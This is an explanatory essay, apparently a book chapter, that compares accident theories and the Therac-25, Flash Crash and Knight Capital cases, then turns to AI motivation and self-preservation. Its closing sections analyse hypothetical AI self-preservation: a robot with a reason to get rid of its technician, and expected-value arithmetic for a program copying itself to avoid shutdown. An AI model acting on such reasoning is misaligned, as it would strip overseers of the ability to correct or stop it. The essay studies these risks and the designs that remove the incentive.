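A year before the first Therac-25 overdose, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some kinds of system, however hard people try to prevent them. His main example was the near disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, though they may be very rare.

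Perrow classified systems along two dimensions. *Interactive complexity* is the degree to which parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or, when something goes wrong, understand. *Tight coupling* means that parts are connected so directly that a disturbance spreads too fast for anyone to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can fill in for an absent one and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. In a later case, trading programs that reacted to one another's prices were both as well.

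Perrow argues that adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. Princeton University Press's page on *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Several safeguards may also fail together for the same reason, an event engineers call a common-cause failure.

Other researchers soon pointed to organisations that seemed to be exceptions. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and *Organizing for Reliability* describes the best of these organisations as "nearly error free" despite dangerous work under time pressure. According to Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, the researchers thought that such *high-reliability organisations* put safety first, keep backups, train constantly and often in simulations, and encourage people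 to watch for trouble. They also let people close to the work make decisions, while a shared culture keeps everyone's aims aligned. This last point responds to Perrow, who thought that an organisation could not be centralised and decentralised at once.

A clean record does little to settle the dispute. Suppose a kind of plant averages one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, whoever runs it. An organisation that runs one for 50 years has about a 95 percent chance of avoiding an accident by luck alone. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000 years, researchers would need about 3,000 accident-free years of operation, for example 100 plants over 30 years.

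Better evidence would come from comparing many organisations that use the same technology but run it differently. Researchers would have to rate each organisation's practices before seeing its accident record, because otherwise "high reliability" might only mean that it has not had an accident yet. If accidents became steadily rarer as practices improved, without levelling off, Perrow's claim that they are inevitable would look wrong. It would look right if the rate levelled off despite better practices and fell further only when engineers simplified the system or loosened its coupling.

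Williams and Yampolskiy report an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that the two theories describe different periods. A well-run organisation may stay safe for years while its daily practice drifts away from its written procedures. Then an emergency requires close coordination that people are no longer ready for, and a normal accident follows. This is plausible, but it makes the dispute harder to settle, because after any accident defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that the organisation had stopped being a high-reliability one. That reply would be convincing only if somebody had measured the drift beforehand.

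The Therac-25 and Patriot cases fit high-reliability theory slightly better than Perrow's normal accident theory. At Dhahran, the warning had arrived two weeks earlier and the remedy took 90 seconds. The interlocks on the Therac-20 were an added safeguard that prevented injuries. But Perrow distinguished normal accidents from the more common kind in which a component simply fails. He could have put both cases in the second group, so they are not much of a test of his theory.

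### Accidents without a failed part

The computer scientist Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 with Turner, criticised both schools. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that they confuse reliability with safety, among other faults. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that the findings about high-reliability organisations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

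A part is *reliable* if it does what its specification says, and a system is *safe* if it does not cause unacceptable harm. A system can be reliable but unsafe, like the delivery robot that breaks a vase, or unreliable but safe, like Borger's Therac-20, which kept blowing fuses. Accidents can therefore happen even when every part works as specified, because the specification is wrong or the parts interact badly. Leveson and Turner describe the coding errors in the Therac-25 as unusual. In their experience, most computer-related accidents come from requirements that leave out some condition of the system or its surroundings.

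Williams and Yampolskiy describe how early adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run, could keep a plant steady for a long time and then suddenly make it oscillate, even though no part had broken. While the plant was calm, its signals contained too little information for the controller to estimate how the plant behaved, so the estimates drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing information, the estimates recovered, and the plant became steady again.

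Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), appears in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Applying STPA to the Therac-25 has the benefit of hindsight, because AECL designed the machine before the method existed, but the example shows how the method works.

The analysis begins with *losses*, the outcomes people want to avoid. For the Therac-25, these would be radiation injuries and untreated cancers. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to each loss, such as a beam too strong for the equipment in its path. They turn each hazard into a design constraint, in this case that the beam must never come on at X-ray strength unless the target and filter are in place.

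The *control structure* comes next. It is a diagram showing which people and components give commands to which others, and what information comes back. The operator commands the software, and the software commands the turntable, the magnets and the beam. Switches and dose chambers send signals back to the software, which updates the operator's screen. The operator should also be able to see and hear the patient. Higher up, hospitals report problems to AECL and regulators, who can order changes. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a *process model*, which is its current information about the state of the thing it controls.

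The third step goes through each command and looks for *unsafe control actions*. There are four types:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example: turning on the beam |
|---|---|
| The controller fails to give a command that safety requires | The beam stays off and the tumour goes untreated |
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The beam comes on at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron or mirror position |
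| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The beam comes on before the program has acted on a correction |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The beam stays on after the patient has had the prescribed dose |

The fourth type also mattered at Tyler. The original software cut the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a fatal dose.

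The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The software might turn on the beam with the turntable in the wrong position because it missed a correction, skipped a check or received a wrong signal from a switch. An operator might press "P" after an overdose because the screen showed an underdose, stoppages were routine and the intercom was broken. AECL might leave the machine in service because nobody there was following up reports from hospitals, as American regulators later found.

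An analysis of single component failures, which considers the effect of each part breaking in turn, would have missed most of the causes of injury at Tyler. The turntable, the magnets and the keyboard all worked, and the computer carried out its instructions correctly. Injury required a fast correction by the operator, a program that failed to detect it, no interlock and a misleading display. The fast correction was part of a skilled operator's normal work. AECL's later safety analysis did include software, but assigned a single failure rate to every kind of software event. Leveson and Turner compare this to using one rate for everything that can go wrong with a car.

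They also say that fault trees are useful for showing how several failures combine, so STPA is not the only method that looks beyond individual components. The consultant in Hamilton asked for an independent turntable check in September 1985, long before STPA existed. STPA would have led to a requirement that the beam stay off whenever the settings disagree. It would not have found the faulty variable or the one-byte counter, but an interlock that met this requirement would have protected against either bug.

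STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is, and it relies on people to come up with the scenarios, so some can be missed. In the Patriot's case, somebody would have had to ask what happens if a crew leaves the system on for four days. Analysts using STPA have a reason to ask this, because they examine the information the computer acts on, including the clock, but the method cannot guarantee that they will.

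The last step is also harder when the controller has learned its behaviour from data. Engineers could read the Therac-25's program and find the variable that was wrong, but a trained network may have no single variable for the turntable's position. One response is to train a second program to explain failures. Williams and Yampolskiy describe work by Das and colleagues in which a learned model explained the cause of each of a simulated household robot's failures in ordinary language. About 90 percent of the explanations were accurate, and the errors fell into closely related categories. Inexperienced users corrected the failures more accurately when given an explanation, especially one that included a reason, such as an object being out of the robot's reach.

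Williams and Yampolskiy want such tools studied in real applications, because an explanation is one more part that can fail. They argue that a system that reports only a malfunction is easier to fix than one that gives misleading information. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges disagreed, which added to the confusion. The operator in Tyler saw both an error code that explained nothing and a false dose reading.

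## Trading and pricing programs that reacted to one another, 2010 to 2012

In April 2011, pricing programs used by two booksellers on Amazon raised the price of a textbook about flies to $23,698,655.93. Each program correctly followed a simple rule, and the price resulted from how the two rules interacted. Neither seller could have found the cause in its own program alone, whereas AECL's engineers could in principle have found the Therac-25's bugs by reading their own code.

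*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how two Amazon sellers priced Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was published in 1992 and out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies each cost over $1.7 million. Eisen checked the page every day and worked out the sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

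The prices Eisen recorded fit these multipliers almost exactly. The cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91 when he first looked. If bordeebook responds and the two sellers then go through two full rounds, bordeebook's price comes to about $3,536,674. Eisen saw a price of $3,536,675.57 at the end of the next day.

One round multiplies the price by both numbers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

So the price grew by about 27 percent each round. At one round a day, a book that started at $100 would cost about $840,000 after 38 days and $1.07 million after 39.

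Either rule would have been harmless if a person had set the other seller's price. Profnath apparently wanted to have the cheapest copy by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. In that case, it would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it needed a higher price to cover the cost. Together, the two rules drove prices up because the product of their multipliers was greater than one. If both sellers had used 0.9983, the product would have been 0.9966, and the price would have halved about every 204 rounds.

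On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Nobody seems to have paid the higher prices, so the harm was slight. But the case shows how an environment that looks closed can be open. A seller's program can read every price on the page, as a chess program can read the position of every piece, but it can't read the rule that will set a rival's next price, which the rival may change at any time. The same is true wherever programs with different owners interact, including on the networks where groups of language-model agents now work.

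### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

A year earlier, programs reacting to one another had helped cause a much larger disturbance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their reconstruction that October in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

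Much of the trading was in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. News of the European debt crisis had unsettled investors all day. By 2:30 p.m., the value of orders waiting to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. This reduced the market's *liquidity*, its capacity to absorb a large sale without a large change in price.

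At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". In an earlier sale of this size, the company had used both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes.

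Tying sales to volume makes sense as long as high volume means that many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand at a time, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although long-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

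By 2:45:13, the fast traders were largely trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Under the selling program's rule, that volume justified selling another 2,430 contracts, about twelve times as many as these traders had taken on, so volume no longer indicated demand. The E-Mini's price fell by 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds, and outstanding buy orders were down to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

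At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

Trouble then began in individual shares. Traders who had bought cheap E-Minis had been selling the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after a sharp fall so that staff could check the data for errors. Some of these firms then withdrew altogether. A customer's order to sell at any available price could now be filled only at a *stub quote*, a price far from the market that a firm posts to meet its duty to quote a price. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

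### How much one selling program explains

The regulators' figures show that the program did not push prices down by itself. By 2:45, it had sold about 35,000 contracts, while long-term sellers as a group had sold over 80,000 more than they bought. It then sold the remaining 40,000 in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, yet prices rose because there were more buyers.

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the day the report came out, that there was no single culprit. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, had testified in May that its markets had functioned properly and that it had cancelled no trades. That may well be true of the exchange's own systems, but it is a claim about reliability, which Leveson distinguished from safety.

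*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) examined detailed records of who traded what. Their slides on the paper state that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded in the same way on 6 May as on the three days before. This can be consistent with the regulators' account, because trading habits that were harmless on an ordinary day could still mislead a program that sold according to volume on a day with few buyers.

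In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to move the price. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the accusation against every recorded change in the E-Mini's list of waiting orders, down to the millisecond. Sell orders had piled up before the crash, as the government said, but at prices too far from the market to trade. On the other days they studied, imbalances between buy and sell orders so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash and found the regulators' earlier explanation consistent with the data. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud later in 2016, but his plea did not establish whether his orders moved the market that afternoon.

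Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer another explanation in *The Flash Crash*. They blame a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line. Without arbitrage, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in a single market. They call their evidence suggestive, and Yueshen has written for INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood.

A large sale in a market already short of buyers remains the best-supported explanation. A more exact one is hard to give because, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, nobody can rerun the day and outsiders cannot see the trading programs' rules. They also concede that some program might have been reacting to orders priced far from the market, like Sarao's.

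### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of an error in its computers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, and nobody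 checked the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

From about 8:01 that morning, before trading went wrong, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the failure began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a fault, but doing so started Power Peg on those servers as well.

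The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices. It fixed that system without asking whether others could also send bad orders. AECL had made much the same mistake with the Therac-25 by correcting one flaw at a time. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

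### Three different causes

| | Amazon booksellers | Flash Crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Two pricing rules formed a feedback loop | Volume stopped indicating how many buyers there were | An installation left old code on one server |
| Did the programs do what their owners had set them to do? | Yes | Apparently | No, one server ran code that Knight had retired |
| How could someone have found the problem beforehand? | By examining both rules together | By testing the selling rule in a market with few buyers | By checking the eighth server |
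| A simple safeguard | A maximum price | A limit on price or speed of sale | A second check, and an automatic limit on the firm's positions |

The causes overlap somewhat, since the selling program in the Flash Crash was also part of a loop. Its sales gave the fast traders more contracts to pass around, and their trading raised the program's selling target. But Knight could have found its error on its own, while the booksellers, to foresee their problem, would have had to share their rules with a competitor, or at least ask what would happen if the other price also came from a program.

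Knight is clearly accountable for its router. Responsibility is harder to assign in the booksellers' case, because the first question in Critch and Russell's scheme, whether one unified group created the technology, has no good answer there. But each seller could have prevented the spiral by setting a maximum price, so the harm was avoidable even though responsibility was diffuse.

### Circuit breakers

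A *circuit breaker* automatically pauses trading when a price moves too far or too fast. It loosens what Perrow called tight coupling by giving people time to act between trades. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a later version of the Chicago safeguard. The exchange stops matching buyers with sellers for a few seconds, while customers can still enter, change or cancel orders. After the Flash Crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers for every stock in the S&P 500.

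The five-second trading pause in 2010 is the best-known success for this remedy, though it is uncertain whether the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later as prices fell. Shortly after the pause, when the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and prices started to recover straight afterwards. Traders may have come back because of the pause, because they could now tell which prices were out of date, or for both reasons.

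A pause also does not change the programs' rules. If Amazon had suspended listings of *The Making of a Fly* for a day whenever the price jumped by 20 percent, the two pricing programs would have resumed raising their prices the next day unless someone had used the pause to examine them. A pause in one place can also cause harm in another. The stub-quote trades of 6 May 2010 happened partly because safeguards at many firms had taken those firms out of the market at the same time, when other people's orders depended on them.

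A circuit breaker triggered by price can miss a fault whose effects are spread across many stocks. The SEC counted 37 stocks that moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made over half the trades, so a 10 percent threshold might have left most of the 154 affected stocks trading. A limit on the firm's total position would have worked better. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected its stray trades, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. The firm ended up with $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times the limit.

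Trading programs that learn by trial and error could cause a slower kind of harm. Suppose several firms use such programs, and each program earns less when it competes hard with the others. The programs might all learn to hold back, even though nobody told them to collude and they could not communicate. Other investors would then lose a little on many trades, with no sudden fall in price to trip a circuit breaker.

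## Whether a machine must feel or have something at stake to be dangerous

A program can cause harm without having any motivation. In October 2014, the philosopher John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom of Oxford University warned that machines far more capable than people might one day destroy humanity. Searle replied that computers "rising up and killing us" were not a real danger, because a computer has no motivation of its own. But within the previous few years, a trading program with no motivation had cost Knight Capital over $460 million.

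### What Searle's argument rules out

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an essay from a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the main passages of the review. They amount to an argument with three premises:

1. A machine that set out by itself to destroy people out of malice would need real malice, and not just behaviour that looks malicious.
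2. Only something conscious can have a real motive.
3. Computers are not conscious. People design them to behave as if they had beliefs and desires.

If all three are true, no computer will ever destroy people out of malice.

Philosophers usually attack the claim that computers are not conscious. Searle explained part of his thinking about it in The New York Review of Books, in a reply to a letter from Luciano Floridi, whose book he had reviewed there. He argued that information exists either in conscious thought or in derivative forms, such as books, computers and temperature gauges, which depend on conscious minds. On this view, a gauge reading of 90 degrees is information for the engineer who looks at it but not for the gauge. Searle still thought a machine with a mind was possible. Ned O'Gorman reports in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that he allowed for machines that might someday duplicate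 what a brain does. Such a machine would differ from a simulation of a brain in the way that an artificial heart, which pumps blood, differs from a computer model of a heart.

But even if he was right about consciousness, his argument doesn't rule out accidents. He asked who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly airplanes, drive cars and win at chess. He also found it easy to imagine somebody programming robots to kill every person in sight. So he accepted that a machine without consciousness can act effectively in the world, and that it can kill people when someone wants it to. Such a machine can also cause harm that nobody intended, such as crashing an airplane it is flying.

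In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) argued that any danger from AI comes from its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. He pointed out that Google had gone to great lengths to make its driverless cars safe, which would have been pointless if a machine had to be conscious to hurt someone. He also listed dangers that involve no malice. A machine might delude itself about what it observes, or alter the source of approval for its actions, perhaps by changing the people who give it.

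Hibbard was a little unfair to quote Searle's remark that behaviour is "irrelevant" if the inner processes are wrong, because Searle was writing about building an artificial brain. Someone who wants to create a mind has failed if she gets only the behaviour, but a pedestrian's safety depends on how the machine behaves.

Searle's inference from "no malice" to "no danger" requires the premise that only a malicious machine could do great harm. The accidents described so far count against that premise. The MIRI essay uses Knight Capital as its example of harmful code without malice, and Wiener's bottle factory would also illustrate the point. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who states the lesson of the vase in general terms, without mentioning what the program feels. He explains that a program will often push the variables that its objective leaves out to extreme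 values, and people may care about one of them.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, counts against a more modest version of Searle's position. A defender of Searle could say that a mindless machine might cause a crash or a trading loss but could not destroy humanity, because people would resist, and overcoming their resistance would take long, flexible planning that requires real intentions. Searle denied that Deep Blue literally played chess, since it was not conscious of anything, yet it found moves that defeated a resisting opponent. The MIRI essay describes a person trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue steers. That person would care how good the moves were, whether or not the machine met a definition of "chess player".

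Deep Blue worked in a closed environment, so it doesn't prove that an unconscious program could plan as well in an open one. MIRI concedes that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out that human-level planning requires it. But if it does, any machine capable of such planning would be conscious, and Searle's reassurance would not apply to it. Bostrom left the matter open by defining superintelligence in a way that was "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience.

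Searle's argument therefore rules out only the resentful robot of science fiction. This has some value, because some people do fear such robots, but Samuel had already made much the same point against Wiener when he denied that machines have a will.

### Four views about stakes

Searle took a machine's lack of motives as reassuring. Other writers look at the same lack and find it worrying, and they disagree about whether to do anything about it:

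- Searle held that a computer has no feelings and so no motives, and that it is therefore no danger of its own accord.
- The philosopher John Haugeland (1979) and the computer scientist Terry Winograd (2024) held that computers do not care about anything. Some of their readers conclude that a computer's judgement is not to be trusted.
- Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019), and later Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, proposed giving machines something to lose, in the hope of making them more capable and more considerate.
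- Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warned that very capable machines would be more dangerous if they tried to preserve themselves.

### Computers that don't give a damn

Haugeland's 1979 paper, *Understanding Natural Language*, contains the best-known sentence in this debate: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." The paper was about understanding rather than safety. Haugeland argued that people follow an ordinary story partly because they grasp what matters to the characters, which they can do because their own lives can go well or badly.

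Others have drawn a lesson about safety from Haugeland's sentence. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) takes it as the reason not to trust software with life-and-death decisions. Winograd also quoted it in his December 2024 essay *Machines of Caring Grace*, but drew a different conclusion. According to slides for a talk by Rousse (2025), a philosopher at the Topos Institute in California, Winograd wanted people to work out how to build systems that support human care. A system could do that without caring about anything itself.

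In a later talk, *What's up with AI*, Winograd (2025) listed the usual candidates for what separates people from computers, including consciousness, intelligence and desire, and added one of his own, care. He also thought it naive to assume that people can write down general human values for a machine to follow. He warned in his slides that values tempt people to think they can state what matters once and for all and then optimise for that statement. Rousse's example is Amazon's commitment to customer satisfaction, which began as concern for customers but, in his view, led to dangerous conditions for workers once the company treated it as a fixed value.

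Rousse (2025), in *Care at the Edge of Automation*, applies this to a thought experiment from Bostrom's book, in which a machine whose only objective is to make paperclips turns the whole planet, including its people, into paperclips. Rousse considers the machine a monster because it cannot ask why paperclips matter or for whose sake anyone should make them. This is close to the reverse of Searle's view that a machine indifferent to everything would have no reason to hurt anyone. Rousse's paperclip machine has no reason to avoid hurting people because it is indifferent to everything except its output.

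Rousse has the stronger argument about accidents. An indifferent program does no harm while idle, but people build programs to do things, and a program that acts without regard to the vase will sometimes break it. It is less clear that care would prevent such accidents. The operator in Tyler presumably cared about her patients, but her concern could not tell her what the beam had done. Care might prompt a person to look for information that no rule requires her to seek, as Fritz Hager did when he kept investigating after AECL's engineers had gone home, but it does not supply that information. Engineers can also protect people against a known hazard with a device that has no concern for anyone, such as the interlocks that prevented these injuries on the Therac-20.

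Haugeland's claim about language has also fared badly as a prediction. Language models with nothing obvious at stake now answer questions about ordinary stories quite well. He could reply that they still do not understand the stories. That may be true, but it is a claim about what goes on inside them, and people can test whether the models' judgement is good enough for a given job without settling that question.

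### Machines with something to lose

If machines are dangerous because they are indifferent, one remedy would be to give them something at stake. The neuroscientists Man and Damasio suggested this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Living things keep their temperature, energy and other conditions within the limits they need to survive, a process called *homeostasis*. The proposed machines would do something similar with soft, vulnerable bodies, so that damage would affect how they behaved. Man and Damasio expected such machines to function better across a range of environments and to exhibit something equivalent to feeling.

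The usual way to turn homeostasis into a program comes from Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), a paper about how animals learn. The program tracks several internal variables, each with a target value. Its *drive* is the distance between the variables' current values and their targets. Its reward at each step is how much the drive falls.

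Suppose that the delivery robot has two such variables. Its battery should be at 90 percent and is at 60, and its motor should be at 40°C and is at 80. The gaps are 30 and 40, so with the ordinary formula for distance:

drive now = √(30² + 40²) = 50

If the robot spends the next ten minutes on its charging dock, the battery rises to 72 percent and the motor cools to 64°C:

drive after docking = √(18² + 24²) = 30, so the reward is 50 − 30 = 20

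If it delivers another parcel instead, the battery falls to 57 percent and the motor warms to 84°C:

drive after delivering = √(33² + 44²) = 55, so the reward is 50 − 55 = −5

The robot docks when it plans one step ahead. Its owner could get the parcel delivered only by adding a separate reward of more than 25 for delivery. The comparison also depends on the designer's choice to count one percentage point of charge as equal to one degree of heat.

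Under this formula, a robot can't accumulate reward by repeatedly draining and recharging its battery, because draining subtracts exactly as much reward as recharging adds. If its drive rises from 30 to 50 and then falls back to 30, the robot receives −20 and then +20. If the program also gives later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones, as most learning programs do, the cycle produces a net loss, and the best strategy is to keep the drive low throughout.

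Rats that repeatedly receive a warning signal before a dose of alcohol, which cools the body, learn to counteract the cooling. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal also learned to warm itself in advance. A program with this kind of reward can therefore learn to prevent a disturbance rather than just respond to one. This supports the part of Man and Damasio's hopes that concerned competent self-maintenance, though in a very small simulated world.

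The evidence about consideration for others is less encouraging. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Man simulated agents that had to keep themselves fed and could share food. The agents learned to share only when the experimenters made one agent's distress affect the other's well-being. Observing that a partner was hungry was not enough, even though the agents had needs of their own.

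Damasio also contributed to the proposal from Christov-Moore and colleagues, as did Rousse, who had suggested that human care probably grows out of fragility and mortality. The group defines a *mortal* agent as one that can enter a state from which it cannot recover. They expect such an agent to seek *empowerment*, a measure of how far its actions can influence what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A robot at a crossroads that can reach four places in one move has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. A broken robot ends up in the same place whatever it does, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

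Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that, over a long enough period, a mortal agent best keeps its options open by learning how the world really works, since that knowledge carries over to new situations. They argue that it also benefits from keeping other agents in good condition, because cooperation opens up possibilities that none of them has alone. They claim only that cooperation is beneficial in "sufficiently interdependent" settings and that looking after oneself means supporting others "in many cases". They outline how researchers might study this but report no experiments.

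Those qualifications matter a great deal for safety. If a robot has a 50 percent chance of still working in a year without its technician and a 95 percent chance with her, it has an excellent reason to keep her well. But if it learns to repair itself, so that its chance without her rises to 98 percent, and she might still decide to scrap it, its survival gives it a reason to get rid of her. An agent that considers people because it depends on them may stop when it no longer does, and Christov-Moore and colleagues want agents to become more capable, which could reduce that dependence. A designer could make the link permanent by wiring the technician's welfare into the robot's drive, as Yoshida and Man did with their agents. But the designer would again have to specify in advance whose welfare counts and how to measure it, and the formula would still omit the vase.

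Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his co-authors argue that a machine with superhuman abilities and even ordinary human instincts for self-preservation could be a serious danger. They say a machine could learn self-preservation by imitating human writing, or adopt it as a means to some other end. Some operators might also build it in deliberately, because they underestimated the risk or thought the profit was worth it. Bengio and his colleagues would rather build systems that explain the world and estimate probabilities without acting on the world.

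The two proposals are partly about different machines. A care robot that avoids falling downstairs and returns to its charger is preserving itself harmlessly, and this probably makes it more useful. The conflict begins when a person wants to switch the machine off and the machine has both a reason and a way to prevent it. Christov-Moore and colleagues have not shown that a mortal agent would let itself be switched off, and they say themselves that empowerment includes a drive for self-preservation.

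### Why a drive does not establish feeling

Nothing in the calculation requires the robot with the low battery to feel anything. "Hungry" is a convenient label for the number 50. A clerk could work out the same drive and reward with a pencil, and writing down a temperature of 80°C would not make him feel hot. Few people think a cold room distresses an ordinary thermostat, though it too has a variable, a target and a gap between them.

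Man and Damasio would answer that the body matters, and that a number in a simulation differs from a battery that can really run out. This distinction is reasonable and resembles Searle's between a model of a heart and an artificial heart, but it doesn't settle the question. A robot with a real battery regulates a physical condition, but so does a refrigerator. Whether a certain kind of regulation gives rise to feeling depends on what feeling is. The robot's behaviour can't decide the matter, because the formula predicts that behaviour equally well whether or not the robot feels anything. Christov-Moore and colleagues borrow some vocabulary from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, but they note that they use his term for mortality to name a formal property of agents, without making a metaphysical claim.

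If a machine did feel, people could wrong it, for instance by making it suffer for no good reason. That would be a serious moral question, but it is separate from whether the machine is dangerous. The MIRI essay compares this to bears. Hikers do not need to know whether a bear is conscious to predict what it will do. Finding out would change how people ought to treat the bear, but probably not the advice on how to store food at a campsite.

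### Omohundro's argument

A machine may also protect itself without a built-in drive to survive. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-protection can follow from almost any objective. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises the argument, which borrows from economics. A system that chooses efficiently between actions will tend to improve its own efficiency, keep its objective from being changed, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, because each of these helps it achieve whatever objective it has. For example, avoiding shutdown during a game would serve even a chess program's objective, because the program cannot win if it is switched off before the game ends.

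The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to a program and not finishing it is worth 0. There is a 20 percent chance that someone will shut the program down first. The expected value of carrying on is:

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80

If the program can remove the risk by an action that lowers the value by 0.05, such as copying itself to another computer, the value becomes 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A program that picks the option with the higher value will copy itself, for the same reason that the delivery robot took the shortest route. Samuel might have called this a subsidiary intention, correctly derived from the programmer's.

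In general, the manoeuvre is worthwhile whenever the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task exceeds the value lost by carrying it out. This makes it more worthwhile for long tasks than for short ones. If the chance of a shutdown is 1 percent an hour, protecting a one-hour task gains only 0.01 and loses 0.05, so the program leaves the switch alone. Over 22 hours, the chance of a shutdown rises to about 20 percent, and protection becomes worthwhile.

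The designer can remove the program's reason to interfere with a shutdown by giving it full credit for the task whenever a person shuts it down. The value of carrying on is then 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 1, more than the 0.95 it would get by interfering. But if a shutdown earned more than finishing the task, the program would have a reason to provoke one. Chin notes that years before anyone ran tests on language models, other researchers worked out formal versions of this idea, in which an agent is indifferent to interruption.

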